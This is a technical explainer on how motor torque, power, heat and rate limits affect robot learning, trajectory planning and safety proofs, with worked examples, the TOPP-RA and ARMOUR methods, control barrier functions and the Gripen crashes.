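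The higher rewards are unsurprising, but the failures are harder to interpret. A character that fails may be too weak to walk, or it may be strong enough but never find a gait by trial and error, because early attempts are clumsy and need more torque than a skilled walk.

Reda and colleagues suggest a torque-limit curriculum for the second case. Training starts with high limits so the policy can discover a gait, then gradually lowers them so it learns to walk with less effort. They based this suggestion on Abdolhosseini's results and didn't test it themselves.

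If a policy is meant for a real robot, a schedule that gradually tightens the simulated motor limits has to end at the real motor's limits, and training has to continue there long enough for the policy to adapt. If the gait it found with strong motors is impossible with the real ones, the policy may have to find another, which gets harder as its commands become less random. Gradual schedules can also fail for other reasons, as one did when Hu and colleagues added static friction to Saturn Lite's simulator.

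Several constraint methods also enforce their limits less strictly at first. Kim and colleagues start with looser cost limits, and CaT starts with a low termination probability. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raise that probability from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, to stop the policy from becoming too cautious early on. These schedules change how violations are penalized, whereas a torque-limit curriculum changes what the simulated robot can physically do.

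### Limits that depend on earlier effort

To represent a motor that weakens as it works, the simulator has to track a state such as temperature and calculate the torque limit from it, which a fixed clip can't do. Suppose the electronics allow 20 N·m up to 70 °C and reduce the limit by 1 N·m for each degree above that. A knee that needs 16 N·m to hold the robot up can supply it until the motor passes 74 °C. Then the leg gives way, the robot falls, and the policy loses reward.

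Thermal rewards discourage a policy from heating the motors, but on their own they don't train it to handle a hot motor losing torque. The policy can learn this if the simulator tracks motor temperature and lowers the torque limit as the motor heats up, provided that some episodes start with hot motors and the policy can measure or infer the lost torque.

Engineers can also combine a tracked state with a penalty, as Ongan and colleagues did for their humanoid's jump to the monkey bars. They modeled the battery's voltage and penalized low voltage to discourage the policy from causing a brownout.

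### Which method suits which limit

Physical limits belong in the simulated dynamics. If a motor can't deliver 40 N·m at its top speed, the simulated motor shouldn't deliver it either, whatever the reward. The simulator should also model the battery's voltage sag, free play in the gears and any derating by the robot's electronics. A penalty can make the policy use impossible torque less often, but the policy still benefits from that torque whenever it incurs the penalty.

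Constraints or penalties should handle behavior that is damaging or merely undesirable, because the real robot can physically do it. For example, a humanoid can land hard enough to break a knee gear. Its simulator should reproduce that impact, since clipping the load would hide the danger, and the training objective should discourage it. A constraint suits a quantity with a known threshold, such as the load on a gear, while a penalty suits one where less is always better, such as energy use.

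A manufacturer's recommended maximum torque can be either a limit the robot can't exceed or a limit on damage. If the motor's electronics enforce it, the simulator should clip torque at that value. If they don't, a policy trained with clipping alone might command 40 N·m where the recommended maximum is 20, and nothing on the real robot would reduce the command. The engineer then has to add the same clip to the robot's controller or train the policy with a constraint on the torque it commands.

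## Checking a planned trajectory against torque, power and heat limits

When a robot follows a planned trajectory, as factory arms do, engineers can check the motion against the motor limits before the robot moves. The plan gives every joint's angle at every moment, and a program can calculate from those angles how much torque and power the motion requires and how much heat it produces. The same check works for a trained policy if engineers run the policy in simulation and treat the recorded motion as the plan.

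### The check, step by step

1. Differentiate the planned angles to get each joint's speed and acceleration at closely spaced times.
2. Solve the rigid-body equation for torque: τ = M(q) a + c(q, v) − J(q)ᵀ f. This calculation is inverse dynamics, the reverse of what a simulator does.
3. Convert joint torque and speed to motor torque and speed, adding the torque needed to overcome friction and accelerate the rotor.
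4. Test each pair of torque and speed against the torque-speed envelope. Shin and colleagues write the voltage limit as −V ≤ (R/K)τ + Kω ≤ V, with a separate limit on peak torque.
5. Add up the electrical power of all the motors, calculate how far the battery voltage sags, and repeat step 4 at the lower voltage.
6. Integrate each motor's temperature over the whole duty cycle (the repeating pattern of work and rest) until its peaks stop rising.

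Skipping the conversion in step 3 can badly distort the heat calculation. According to Ségas and colleagues, the calf motors of the Unitree Go2 have an extra gear ratio of about 1.92. A torque of 10 N·m at the calf joint therefore produces 27% as much heat as the same torque at the thigh.

For step 5, they add the idle power, the heat in the windings and the mechanical power, which is negative when a joint brakes.

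### A joint that passes the torque test and overheats

Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² has to turn 1 radian in T = 0.5 seconds, starting and ending at rest, with no friction or gravity load. A smooth cubic path does this:

q(t) = 3(t/T)² − 2(t/T)³

The speed peaks at 3 radians per second halfway through. The acceleration falls linearly from 24 to −24 radians per second squared, so the torque falls from 12 to −12 N·m. The torque's root-mean-square value, which determines the average heat, is 12/√3 = 6.9 N·m.

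Measured at the joint, the motor has a stall torque of 15 N·m, a no-load speed of 10 radians per second and a continuous torque of 5 N·m. The electronics limit braking torque to 15 N·m.

| Time | Speed | Torque needed | Torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 rad/s | 12 N·m | 15 N·m |
| 0.125 s | 2.25 rad/s | 6 N·m | 11.6 N·m |
| 0.25 s | 3 rad/s | 0 N·m | 10.5 N·m |
| 0.375 s | 2.25 rad/s | −6 N·m | −15 N·m |
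| 0.5 s | 0 rad/s | −12 N·m | −15 N·m |

The move passes with at least 3 N·m to spare.

The power calculation uses the motor's heating constant, which for a motor with a straight torque-speed line is the no-load speed divided by the stall torque, or 0.67 watts per (N·m)² here. At the start of the move, the motor draws 96 watts, all of which becomes heat because the joint isn't yet moving. Checking only the mechanical power, which never exceeds 14 watts, would greatly underestimate the load on the battery.

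The windings produce an average of 32 watts of heat over the move, compared with 17 watts at the continuous torque, so the motor overheats if the joint swings back and forth without a break. Each cycle has to last 0.5 × 6.93²/5² = 0.96 seconds to bring the root-mean-square torque down to 5 N·m, so the joint has to rest for 0.46 seconds after each move.

The motor would overheat only after many moves in a row. If running at its continuous torque would eventually warm it to its limit, 60 °C above its surroundings, and its thermal time constant is 20 minutes, each move adds at most 0.05 °C. After 100 moves without a rest, the motor is about 5 °C warmer. It passes the limit after about 15 minutes, or 1,770 moves, and would eventually settle at 115 °C above its surroundings if the moves continued.

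Averaging the squared torque works when the cycle is short compared with the thermal time constant. In Ségas and colleagues' model of the Go2, the thermal network reduces the effect of variations faster than 1 Hz by a factor of more than 2,000.

For longer cycles, the program has to integrate the temperature over time. If the joint alternates between 10 minutes of continuous swinging and 10 minutes of rest, its root-mean-square torque is 4.9 N·m, just under the continuous rating. But the temperature rise eventually peaks at about 72 °C in each cycle, 12 °C above the limit.

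### Slowing down a plan that fails

An engineer can often fix a failing plan by making it slower. If a motion takes k times as long, every speed is divided by k and every acceleration by k². Without friction, the torque becomes:

τ = gravity torque + (the rest of the torque)/k²

Moving the example joint in 0.4 seconds would require a peak torque of 18.75 N·m, more than its stall torque of 15 N·m. Stretching the move by a factor of 1.12, to 0.45 seconds, reduces the peak to 15 N·m. With a constant gravity load of 4 N·m, only 11 N·m remains for acceleration, so the move has to take 0.52 seconds. Slowing down doesn't help if gravity alone requires more than 15 N·m.

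Slowing down also helps with heat. The example joint can move in 0.5 seconds and then rest for 0.46 seconds, or it can move in 0.59 seconds without resting. Both schedules have a root-mean-square torque of 5 N·m, but the cycle with the slower move takes 39% less time.

A torque check can also show where a robot can lift more than its rated payload, because the gravity load depends on posture and manufacturers typically base the rating on the worst posture. In *Dynamics-Compliant Trajectory Diffusion for Super-Nominal Payload Manipulation*, Pasricha, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to plan motions for a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm carrying heavy loads. Up to 67.6% of the arm's workspace remained usable with more than three times the rated payload. The study covered limits on joint angle, speed, acceleration and torque, so the result doesn't show that the arm could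 repeat such lifts for hours without overheating.

### The fastest timing along a path

Slowing the whole plan by the same factor wastes time when only part of the motion exceeds a limit. Bobrow, Dubowsky and Gibson showed in the 1980s how to find the fastest timing for a robot arm moving along a fixed path.

Let s be the position along the path, u the acceleration along it, and x the square of the speed along it. The path determines how each joint's speed and acceleration depend on x and u. Substituting them into the inverse dynamics, without friction, gives each joint's torque:

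τ = A(s) u + B(s) x + C(s)

A comes from inertia, B from the curvature of the path and other effects that grow with speed squared, and C from gravity. All three are known once the path is fixed. A torque limit of ±15 N·m becomes two linear bounds on u and x at each point. Even an arm with 50 joints has only these two unknowns per point, as long as its motion determines the torques uniquely. A legged robot with both feet on the ground has more unknowns, because different combinations of joint torques and foot forces can produce the same motion.

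Pham and Pham's TOPP-RA algorithm solves the problem in two passes (*A New Approach to Time-Optimal Path Parameterization based on Reachability Analysis*, 2017). It divides the path into short segments of length Δ, and x increases by 2Δu over each segment.

1. The backward pass starts at the end of the path. At each point, it calculates the range of x from which the robot can still reach the end at the required speed without exceeding a limit.
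2. The forward pass starts at the beginning and chooses the highest acceleration that keeps x within the range for the next point.

The backward pass prevents the robot from approaching a bend too fast to slow down in time. If the starting speed lies outside the allowed range, the algorithm reports that no timing works.

On a problem with 500 segments and 30 constraints, TOPP-RA took 30 ms, while an older program based on numerical integration took 455 ms. Almost all the difference came from setup and extracting the finished trajectory, since both programs found the timing itself in under 30 ms. TOPP-RA also solved every random test problem, while the older program failed on some with 40 or more constraints. For a 50-joint legged robot with limits on torque and foot friction, TOPP-RA took 0.45 seconds and the older program took 4.5 seconds.

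With a constant torque limit of 15 N·m, the example joint moves fastest with bang-bang timing, which applies full torque for half the move and full braking for the rest, and takes 0.37 seconds. But the joint reaches 5.5 radians per second just before it brakes, and the motor can deliver only 6.8 N·m at that speed. When the torque limit follows the motor's real torque-speed line, the fastest move takes 0.39 seconds.

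Adding that line to TOPP-RA is difficult because it introduces a term with √x. The set of allowed values is then not convex, so a point between two allowed points may not be allowed. Pham and Pham describe this problem for viscous friction, which has the same mathematical form. One solution replaces √x with a straight line that touches the curve from above. The planner then overestimates the torque lost to speed, so it stays inside the envelope but gives up some performance.

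### Planning for heat

The fastest single move can be a poor choice for repeated work. The table shows how much rest the example joint needs to keep its root-mean-square torque at 5 N·m.

| Move | Duration | RMS torque during move | Rest needed | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest the motor allows | 0.39 s | 12.9 N·m | 2.18 s | 2.57 s |
| Fastest cubic | 0.45 s | 8.7 N·m | 0.89 s | 1.34 s |
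| Original cubic | 0.50 s | 6.9 N·m | 0.46 s | 0.96 s |
| Slower cubic | 0.59 s | 5.0 N·m | none | 0.59 s |

The fastest move takes a third less time than the slowest one, but its full cycle takes more than four times as long.

A planner can include heat in its objective. *Time-Optimal Path Tracking for Cooperative Manipulators* (2023) describes an established way to write the timing problem as a single convex optimization, which standard software can solve reliably. Adding a penalty on the time integral of squared torque keeps the problem convex. The engineer can then raise the penalty's weight until the motor passes the temperature check.

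In *Optimization of complex robot applications under real physical limitations*, Guilbert, Joly and Wieber (2009) find the fastest motion along a fixed path under thermal limits. They address complex factory cells, where the robot's interactions with its surroundings are hard to model. Their method splits the problem into two levels, one using models and the calculus of variations, the other using measurements and a derivative-free search algorithm. This lets them optimize the speed without knowing the interactions in advance.

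The method in *Optimization of Industrial Applications with Hardware in the Loop* runs candidate motions on the real robot and penalizes excessive temperature and torque. The measurements can include heat from friction or contact that a model leaves out, but testing each candidate takes time on the robot.

Industrial planners often have other limits too. *Optimal time trajectories for industrial robots with torque, power, jerk and energy* describes how to plan motion around obstacles with limits on power, total energy and jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Without a jerk limit, the fastest timing switches abruptly between accelerating and braking, which can make an arm vibrate.

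The German Aerospace Center's *Optimal Motion Planning* describes planning software for KUKA arms that accounts for the torque limits of motors and gearboxes as well as motor speed. It reports that the arms moved up to 30% faster, with vibrations up to five times smaller. These are the developers' own best-case figures.

### Planning flips with motor limits

A planner can't simply slow down a flip, because gravity determines how long the robot stays in the air. In *The MIT Humanoid Robot*, Chignoli, Kim and colleagues (2021) therefore included motor limits in the planner. Their robot was still a design, about 0.7 m tall and weighing 21 kg, but they had built its two types of motor and measured their torque on a test bench.

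The planner chooses the robot's joint angles, overall momentum and foot forces. Its equations don't include joint torques, and calculating them exactly would make the problem much harder to solve. Chignoli and colleagues found that foot forces accounted for most of the torque, so they used τ ≈ −J(q)ᵀ f and left out gravity and the torque needed to accelerate the legs. They also simplified how J depends on three of the leg joints and replaced the torque-speed curve with straight lines.

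| Motion | Planning time without motor limits | With motor limits |
|---|---|---|
| 180° spinning jump | 4.09 s | 4.67 s |
| Forward jump | 2.43 s | 3.10 s |
| Sideways jump | 2.98 s | 3.24 s |
| Front flip | 3.35 s | 5.29 s |
| Back flip | 6.51 s | 8.77 s |

Chignoli and colleagues report that including the limits increased planning time by 28.2% on average. Without the limits, the planned takeoff for the spinning jump required more torque than the motors could deliver. Adding them kept the takeoff within every limit, even though this jump was a hard case for the simplified equations.

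They then simulated the complete motions, including landings, with a more detailed motor model. At each step, the simulator calculated the battery voltage from the total power P:

V = ½(V₀ + √(V₀² − 4PR_b))

V₀ is the open-circuit voltage, and R_b is the battery's internal resistance. For the 40 V battery in the earlier example, a load of 2,000 watts lowers the voltage to 34.1 V. Above the battery's peak output of 4,000 watts, the equation has no solution.

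In Chignoli and colleagues' simulated front flip, the torques almost never exceeded the limits. But the simulator estimated electrical power by dividing mechanical power by efficiency, so if the efficiency is constant, a motor that pushes without moving appears to use no power. Shin and colleagues also point out that the study considered only the part of the envelope where motors speed a joint up, not the part where they brake it. Chignoli and colleagues did not test the flips on a real robot.

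### What a check at sample points misses

A program that checks a plan at separate points can miss a violation between them. For example, if it samples the torque every 40 ms, a 25 Hz vibration looks constant because every sample falls at the same point in its cycle.

Such violations are ordinary numerical errors, and Pham and Pham calculate how large they can be. With their basic method, the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing between grid points. A more careful version also applies the limits at the end of each segment, and its error shrinks with the square of the spacing. In the test with the legged robot, the careful version took 1.6 seconds to find the timing, compared with 0.27 seconds for the basic method.

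An uncertain payload is harder to handle. If the example joint's inertia is 20% higher than expected, the original move needs a peak torque of 14.4 N·m and still passes. But the rest the joint needs rises from 0.46 to 0.88 seconds, because heat grows with the square of torque. The fastest move would fail immediately because it already uses all the available torque. Pham and Pham warn that time-optimal plans are especially vulnerable because they are always at some limit. Their algorithm can plan for a range of inertias by requiring each step to satisfy the limits at every inertia in that range.

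Unplanned contact forces can also invalidate a check, because inverse dynamics includes only the forces in the plan. A 10 N push on the end of a 0.6 m limb can add 6 N·m at the joint.

The robot's controller also adds torque to correct errors as the robot moves. With a PD gain of 50 N·m per radian, an error of 0.06 radians adds 3 N·m, which would use up the example joint's whole margin at the start of the move.

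### Bounding every possible torque

Interval methods replace single numbers with ranges. Suppose the joint's inertia is between 0.45 and 0.55 kg·m², and the controller's corrections add or subtract up to 0.8 N·m. During the first 50 ms of the move, the planned acceleration is between 19.2 and 24 rad/s². Multiplying the inertia and acceleration ranges and adding the corrections gives a torque between 7.8 and 14.0 N·m. This range covers every moment in the 50 ms, including those between sample points.

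The check fails because the highest torque the joint needs during the 50 ms interval exceeds 13.4 N·m, which is all the motor can deliver at the interval's highest speed. The motion is safe, though, because the joint needs the most torque at the start, when it is at rest and the motor can deliver 15 N·m. The check combines the highest torque with the highest speed, although they occur at different times. When the interval is split into two 25 ms halves, both pass.

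Michaux, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Can’t Touch This*, use a more precise kind of range in ARMOUR, a planner and controller for robot arms. A polynomial zonotope is the set of values a polynomial can take when each of its variables lies between −1 and 1. For example, a joint's torque during one interval might be:

τ = 10 + 3k + p

Here k is a choice the planner can make, such as how sharply to accelerate, and p represents the unknown payload. Over all values of k and p, the torque lies between 6 and 14 N·m. If the planner chooses k = −0.5, the range narrows to 7.5–9.5 N·m. An ordinary interval would keep only the limits 6 and 14, without showing how the torque depends on k.

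While the arm moves, ARMOUR repeatedly plans the next part of the motion:

1. It defines a continuous family of possible trajectories for each joint and divides the planning period into intervals.
2. For each interval, it calculates the torques and the space the arm might occupy, allowing for every mass and inertia in the given range.
3. It searches for the trajectory that makes the most progress while staying within the torque, speed and angle limits and avoiding obstacles.

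The torque range also includes feedback corrections. ARMOUR's controller keeps the tracking error within a guaranteed limit despite the uncertain payload, and the planner allows for that error when it calculates torque. The guarantee holds only if the true masses and inertias lie within the given ranges. Michaux and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real arm. They report that it moved objects of uncertain mass safely, while other methods could cause collisions or require motions the arm couldn't perform.

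ARMOUR grew out of ARMTD, which Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*. ARMTD considered the arm's geometry and motion but not torque. Each plan ended with a braking maneuver that would stop the arm if the planner found no safe continuation. *Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) extended ARMOUR's approach to objects that rest on the robot without being fastened, by calculating the range of contact forces and torques on the object while allowing for uncertain friction.

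Several recent methods give guarantees about collisions. *LARC* (2026) checks a finished plan by enclosing the space each link sweeps through. It starts with the whole trajectory as one interval and splits any interval where the check is inconclusive, as in the torque example. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) limits the probability of a collision. It plans joint velocities rather than torques, so an engineer would still have to check whether the motors can produce the required accelerations.

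*CSymPlan* (2026) presents a controller that commands joint torques. The controller is designed to guarantee that the arm reaches its goal without hitting obstacles, as long as disturbances and measurement errors stay within known bounds.

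## What a safety proof is worth when the model omits actuator limits

Methods such as ARMOUR and CSymPlan prove their guarantees for a set of equations that model the robot. If those equations allow torque that the motors can't produce, the real arm can hit something even though the proof is correct. How much of the guarantee still applies to the real arm depends on what kind of claim the engineer proved.

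### Two kinds of claim

Suppose a cart stands still 5 m from a ledge, and its simulated motor can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². The cart can travel at most 4 m in 2 seconds, so no command can send it over the ledge in that time. This remains true if the real motor is weaker than the simulated one, because the cart then can't travel as far.

Now suppose the cart is already rolling toward the ledge, and the engineer wants to prove that some command will stop it in time. The engineer has to find one such command in the model, for instance full braking. If the real brakes are weaker than the model's, the cart can't carry out that command, and there may be no other that works.

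| Claim proved in the model | Real actuator is weaker | Real actuator is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| No command can cause harm | still true | can fail |
| Some command always avoids harm | can fail | still true |

The last column matters too, because a motor can often brake harder than a simple model allows. The table also assumes the rest of the model is right. If the floor slopes toward the ledge by 3°, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² to the cart's acceleration, and the cart can just cover the 5 m after all.

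Most claims that engineers want to prove are that a suitable command always exists, such as one that stops a car or restores a robot's balance. If the model omits actuator limits, the real actuator may be unable to deliver that command. A proof that a particular controller is safe usually has the same weakness, since it assumes that the actuator delivers what the controller commands.

### A certified vehicle that hits the obstacle

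A vehicle braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 10 m/s, with a modeled braking rate of 8 m/s², that is 6.25 m. If an obstacle is 7 m away, the proof succeeds with a margin of 0.75 m.

But if the drive is hot and its electronics have cut the current, it may manage only 5 m/s². The vehicle then needs 10 m. After 7 m, its speed is:

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 7) = √30 ≈ 5.5 m/s

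The robot hits the obstacle at more than half its original speed. Verification would find no error in the calculation, and validation would reveal the problem only if the drive was hot during the test.

Stopping within 7 m requires braking at 7.1 m/s² or more, so the guarantee still holds if the vehicle loses up to about 11% of the modeled braking. An engineer could assume braking of 5 m/s² at all times, but the vehicle would then have to keep 10 m of clear space even when its drive is cool. If the model included temperature, the required distance could grow as the drive heats up.

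### Control barrier functions

A planned trajectory is a single motion, whereas a control barrier function covers every state in a whole region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, review the theory. The engineer chooses a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The function qualifies if, at every state, some available command satisfies:

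dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. The value of h can decrease inside the safe set but not at its edge, where h is zero, so the system can't leave the set.

Engineers often use this condition as a safety filter. Another controller proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition.

The condition holds at a state if at least one available command satisfies it, so it depends on which commands the model allows. With unlimited commands it is easy to satisfy, because a large enough command works at any state where the command has an immediate effect on h. As *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) explains, an engineer then has to check the condition only at the other states.

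Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, show what happens when commands have a limit. In their cruise-control example, a car has to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so h = d − 1.8v, where d is the gap and v is the car's speed. If the car in front drives at a steady v₀ and the car behind brakes at a rate a, then:

dh/dt = v₀ − v + 1.8a

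With unlimited brakes, the car can make this positive at any speed, so h qualifies. But Agrawal and Panagou limit braking to 0.25 g, or 2.45 m/s², so the last term is at most 4.4 m/s. A car at the edge of the safe set can therefore stay in it only if it is closing the gap at no more than 4.4 m/s, though drag raises this limit slightly. If it is closing at 10 m/s, it leaves the safe set even under full braking.

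One simulated controller ignored the braking limit when choosing its commands and then clipped them to that limit. It began to brake at 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds and left the safe set. A second controller, which took the limit into account when choosing its commands, began to brake at 2.9 seconds and stayed in the safe set.

### Shrinking the safe set

A simpler example from the same paper shows which states must be removed from the safe set. The system is dx/dt = x + u, the command u lies between −1 and 1, and the safe set contains every state with x at or below 2. At x = 2, x still rises at a rate of 1 under the strongest correction, u = −1. The system can hold its position only if x is at most 1, because above that the correction is too weak to cancel the growth. From any state between 1 and 2, x will therefore pass 2 whatever the command. Starting at x = 1.5, this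 takes 0.69 seconds with full correction.

Agrawal and Panagou's method finds a smaller set that the system can maintain:

1. Start with h, and calculate the lowest value of dh/dt + α(h) that any allowed command could produce. This gives a new function of the state, b₁.
2. Keep only the states where b₁ is zero or positive. At the edge of the original safe set, no command can take the system out through one of these states.
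3. The system might still leave the region where b₁ is positive, so repeat the calculation with b₁ in place of h as often as necessary.
4. For the last function in the series, show that some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition throughout the remaining set.

Steps 1 to 3 concern every allowed command, so they remain valid if the real actuator is weaker than the modeled one. Step 4 needs one good command, which a weaker actuator may not be able to provide. In the special case where the remaining set never touches the edge of the last region, every allowed command is safe and step 4 is unnecessary. Such a proof would remain valid even if the model omitted the actuator's upper limit.

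Agrawal and Panagou checked step 4 for the cruise-control example by searching numerically for the worst state. The lowest value they found was 2.33, well above zero. But the search problem is generally non-convex, so standard software can miss its true minimum. The result is therefore good evidence rather than a proof. They leave robustness to model errors for future work.

Ames and colleagues describe another method, which starts from a known evasive maneuver such as hard braking or swerving. For each state, h is the smallest safety margin that would occur if the system began the maneuver immediately. For the vehicle in the earlier example, with distance to the obstacle as the margin and full braking as the maneuver, this gives:

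h = d − v²/2a

With a = 8 m/s², h is 0.75 m at the start, so the filter accepts the state. With the true value of 5 m/s², h is −3 m, and the filter would have had to act sooner. The set of states the filter accepts can be smaller than necessary, because the robot might still be able to swerve when it can't brake in time.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, use barrier functions for actuator limits as well as obstacles. Their controller chooses how fast to change the actuator command, which makes the command part of the state, so its limit can be written as a barrier function. They combine all the barrier functions into one with a smooth approximation of the minimum, and demonstrate the method on a ground robot.

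All three methods still depend on the engineer entering the correct limit. If u in the simple example actually lies between −0.8 and 0.8, the maintainable set ends at 0.8, and a system that starts at 0.9 cannot be kept safe even though the proof covers it.

Barrier functions tolerate some error. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modeling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the controller drives it back. This works only if the actuator can carry out the correcting command, and a saturated brake cannot brake any harder.

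### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether the real system's recorded behavior lies inside the model's predictions. The model usually includes some uncertainty, so it predicts a range of outcomes, called the reachable set, for each series of commands. A safety proof then shows that the reachable sets never overlap an unsafe region, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes.

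A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains everything the real system could do, at every time step and in every possible test. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from the model to the real system if and only if the model meets this condition.

A model that permits extra responses to each command makes it harder to prove that some command avoids harm, because the chosen command has to work for every response. Permitting impossible commands makes the proof easier.

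Suppose the vehicle's model predicts that actual braking will be within 0.5 m/s² of the command. An engineer tests this by braking from 10 m/s and measuring the speed after half a second.

| Drive | Commanded braking | Predicted speed | Measured speed | Inside the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 3 m/s² | 8.25–8.75 m/s | 8.5 m/s | yes |
| Hot | 3 m/s² | 8.25–8.75 m/s | 8.5 m/s | yes |
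| Cool | 8 m/s² | 5.75–6.25 m/s | 6.0 m/s | yes |
| Hot | 8 m/s² | 5.75–6.25 m/s | 7.5 m/s | no |

Only a test that combines a hot drive with full braking reveals the missing limit. Testing either condition alone, even a hundred times, would not reveal it.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that no finite set of tests can establish conformance in general. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) defines conformance only relative to a given set of test cases.

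The way engineers fit such models can add to the problem. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) looks for the parameters and uncertainty ranges that give the smallest reachable sets enclosing the measurements from a real robot. Small sets make proofs less conservative, but they leave little room for behavior missing from the measurements.

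One way to choose better tests is to search for failures. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) treats testing as a search for the shared starting conditions and inputs that make the model and the implementation differ most. For a robot, the starting conditions should include motor temperature and battery charge. However, searching on hardware is slow.

### The JAS 39 Gripen

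The Swedish fighter JAS 39 Gripen crashed twice in its early years, and both accidents involved a control system working near its limits. The aircraft is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it steady. The surfaces have a maximum turning speed, which the pilot's commands and the automatic stabilization share.

The first prototype of the JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed while landing on February 2, 1989. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture given that December and published in 2003, control engineer Gunter Stein cites media reports that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the aircraft's control surfaces reached their rate limits. The official conclusions were not yet out when he gave the lecture.

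Stein explains that a large enough disturbance will always make an unstable system with bounded control diverge, just as the simple system above diverges from any x greater than 1. This is true whether the limit is on how far a control can move or how fast. A stability proof that ignores these limits may cover every state, even though the real system is stable only in a region around its normal operation.

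He demonstrates this with a simulated controller for the X-29, a more unstable research aircraft. The aircraft settled after small commands, but once the commands were large enough to saturate the control rate, making them only slightly larger caused it to diverge.

*Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, by Saab engineers Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), describes the same problem in terms of delay. The control system of an aircraft like the Gripen typically has a phase margin of 45°, so an oscillation can lag by an extra eighth of a cycle before the system becomes unstable, and the delay from rate limiting uses up that margin.

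For example, suppose a surface can turn at 60° per second and receives a command to swing back and forth once a second:

| Commanded swing to each side | Actual swing | Extra lag |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 9° | 0° |
| 20° | 15° | 41° |
| 25° | 15° | 53° |

A 9° swing causes no delay, but a 25° swing adds more delay than the margin allows. The margin comes from a linear calculation that omits the rate limit.

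The second crash happened on August 8, 1993, during a display over Stockholm. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), the pilot was leaving a slow turn at about 300 km/h when he briefly moved the stick fully right, then left. The aircraft rolled about 20° too far, and as he corrected, the nose rose unexpectedly. The aircraft began to swing in roll and pitch, then stalled, and he ejected.

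SHK attributes both accidents to flaws in the control system. It also explains pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections add to the swings they are meant to stop, and lists limits on how fast the control surfaces can move among the possible causes.

According to SHK, Saab ran simulations that included the rate limit, increasing turbulence until the pilots' corrections pushed the control surfaces to their maximum speed. When the four wing surfaces spent, on average, more than about 2% of the task at that speed, pilots needed very extensive compensation to keep control. SHK doesn't date these simulations, so they don't show what Saab knew before either crash.

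The flight software also had a warning for test pilots when the control surfaces had been moving at maximum speed for some time. But Saab had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analyzing how the delay affected each warning.

The simulator reproduced the pilots' behavior less well. SHK compares average activity during landings in similar turbulence:

| Test pilot | Stick, in flight | Stick, in simulator | Surfaces, in flight | Surfaces, in simulator |
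|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 23 | 21 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 | 36 | 19 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 18 | 25 |

All three pilots moved the stick less in the simulator, which had simple graphics, no motion and none of the stress of a real flight. But the control surfaces moved more in the simulator for the third pilot. Still, a simulator that encourages gentle flying is a poor way to find out what happens at the rate limit, even if it models that limit correctly.

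The system meant to stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits was also unfinished, and nothing restricted how fast they could move the stick. The flight manual didn't describe the risk of stalling after repeated large stick movements, although Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reports that earlier tests had shown extreme commands could cause a loss of control. SHK describes a "cliff effect", in which the aircraft behaves normally until it suddenly becomes uncontrollable.

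Stein says that engineers can reduce the effect of rate limits by designing the control laws for slower surfaces, but this reduces the aircraft's performance. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson put rate limiters in the software, ahead of the hydraulics, and compensate for the delay the limiters cause. Månsson (2024), also from Saab, writes in *Influence of Control Power Rate on High-Alpha Roll Manoeuvrability* that traditional methods for sizing an aircraft's controls seldom consider how fast those controls must act to give good handling.
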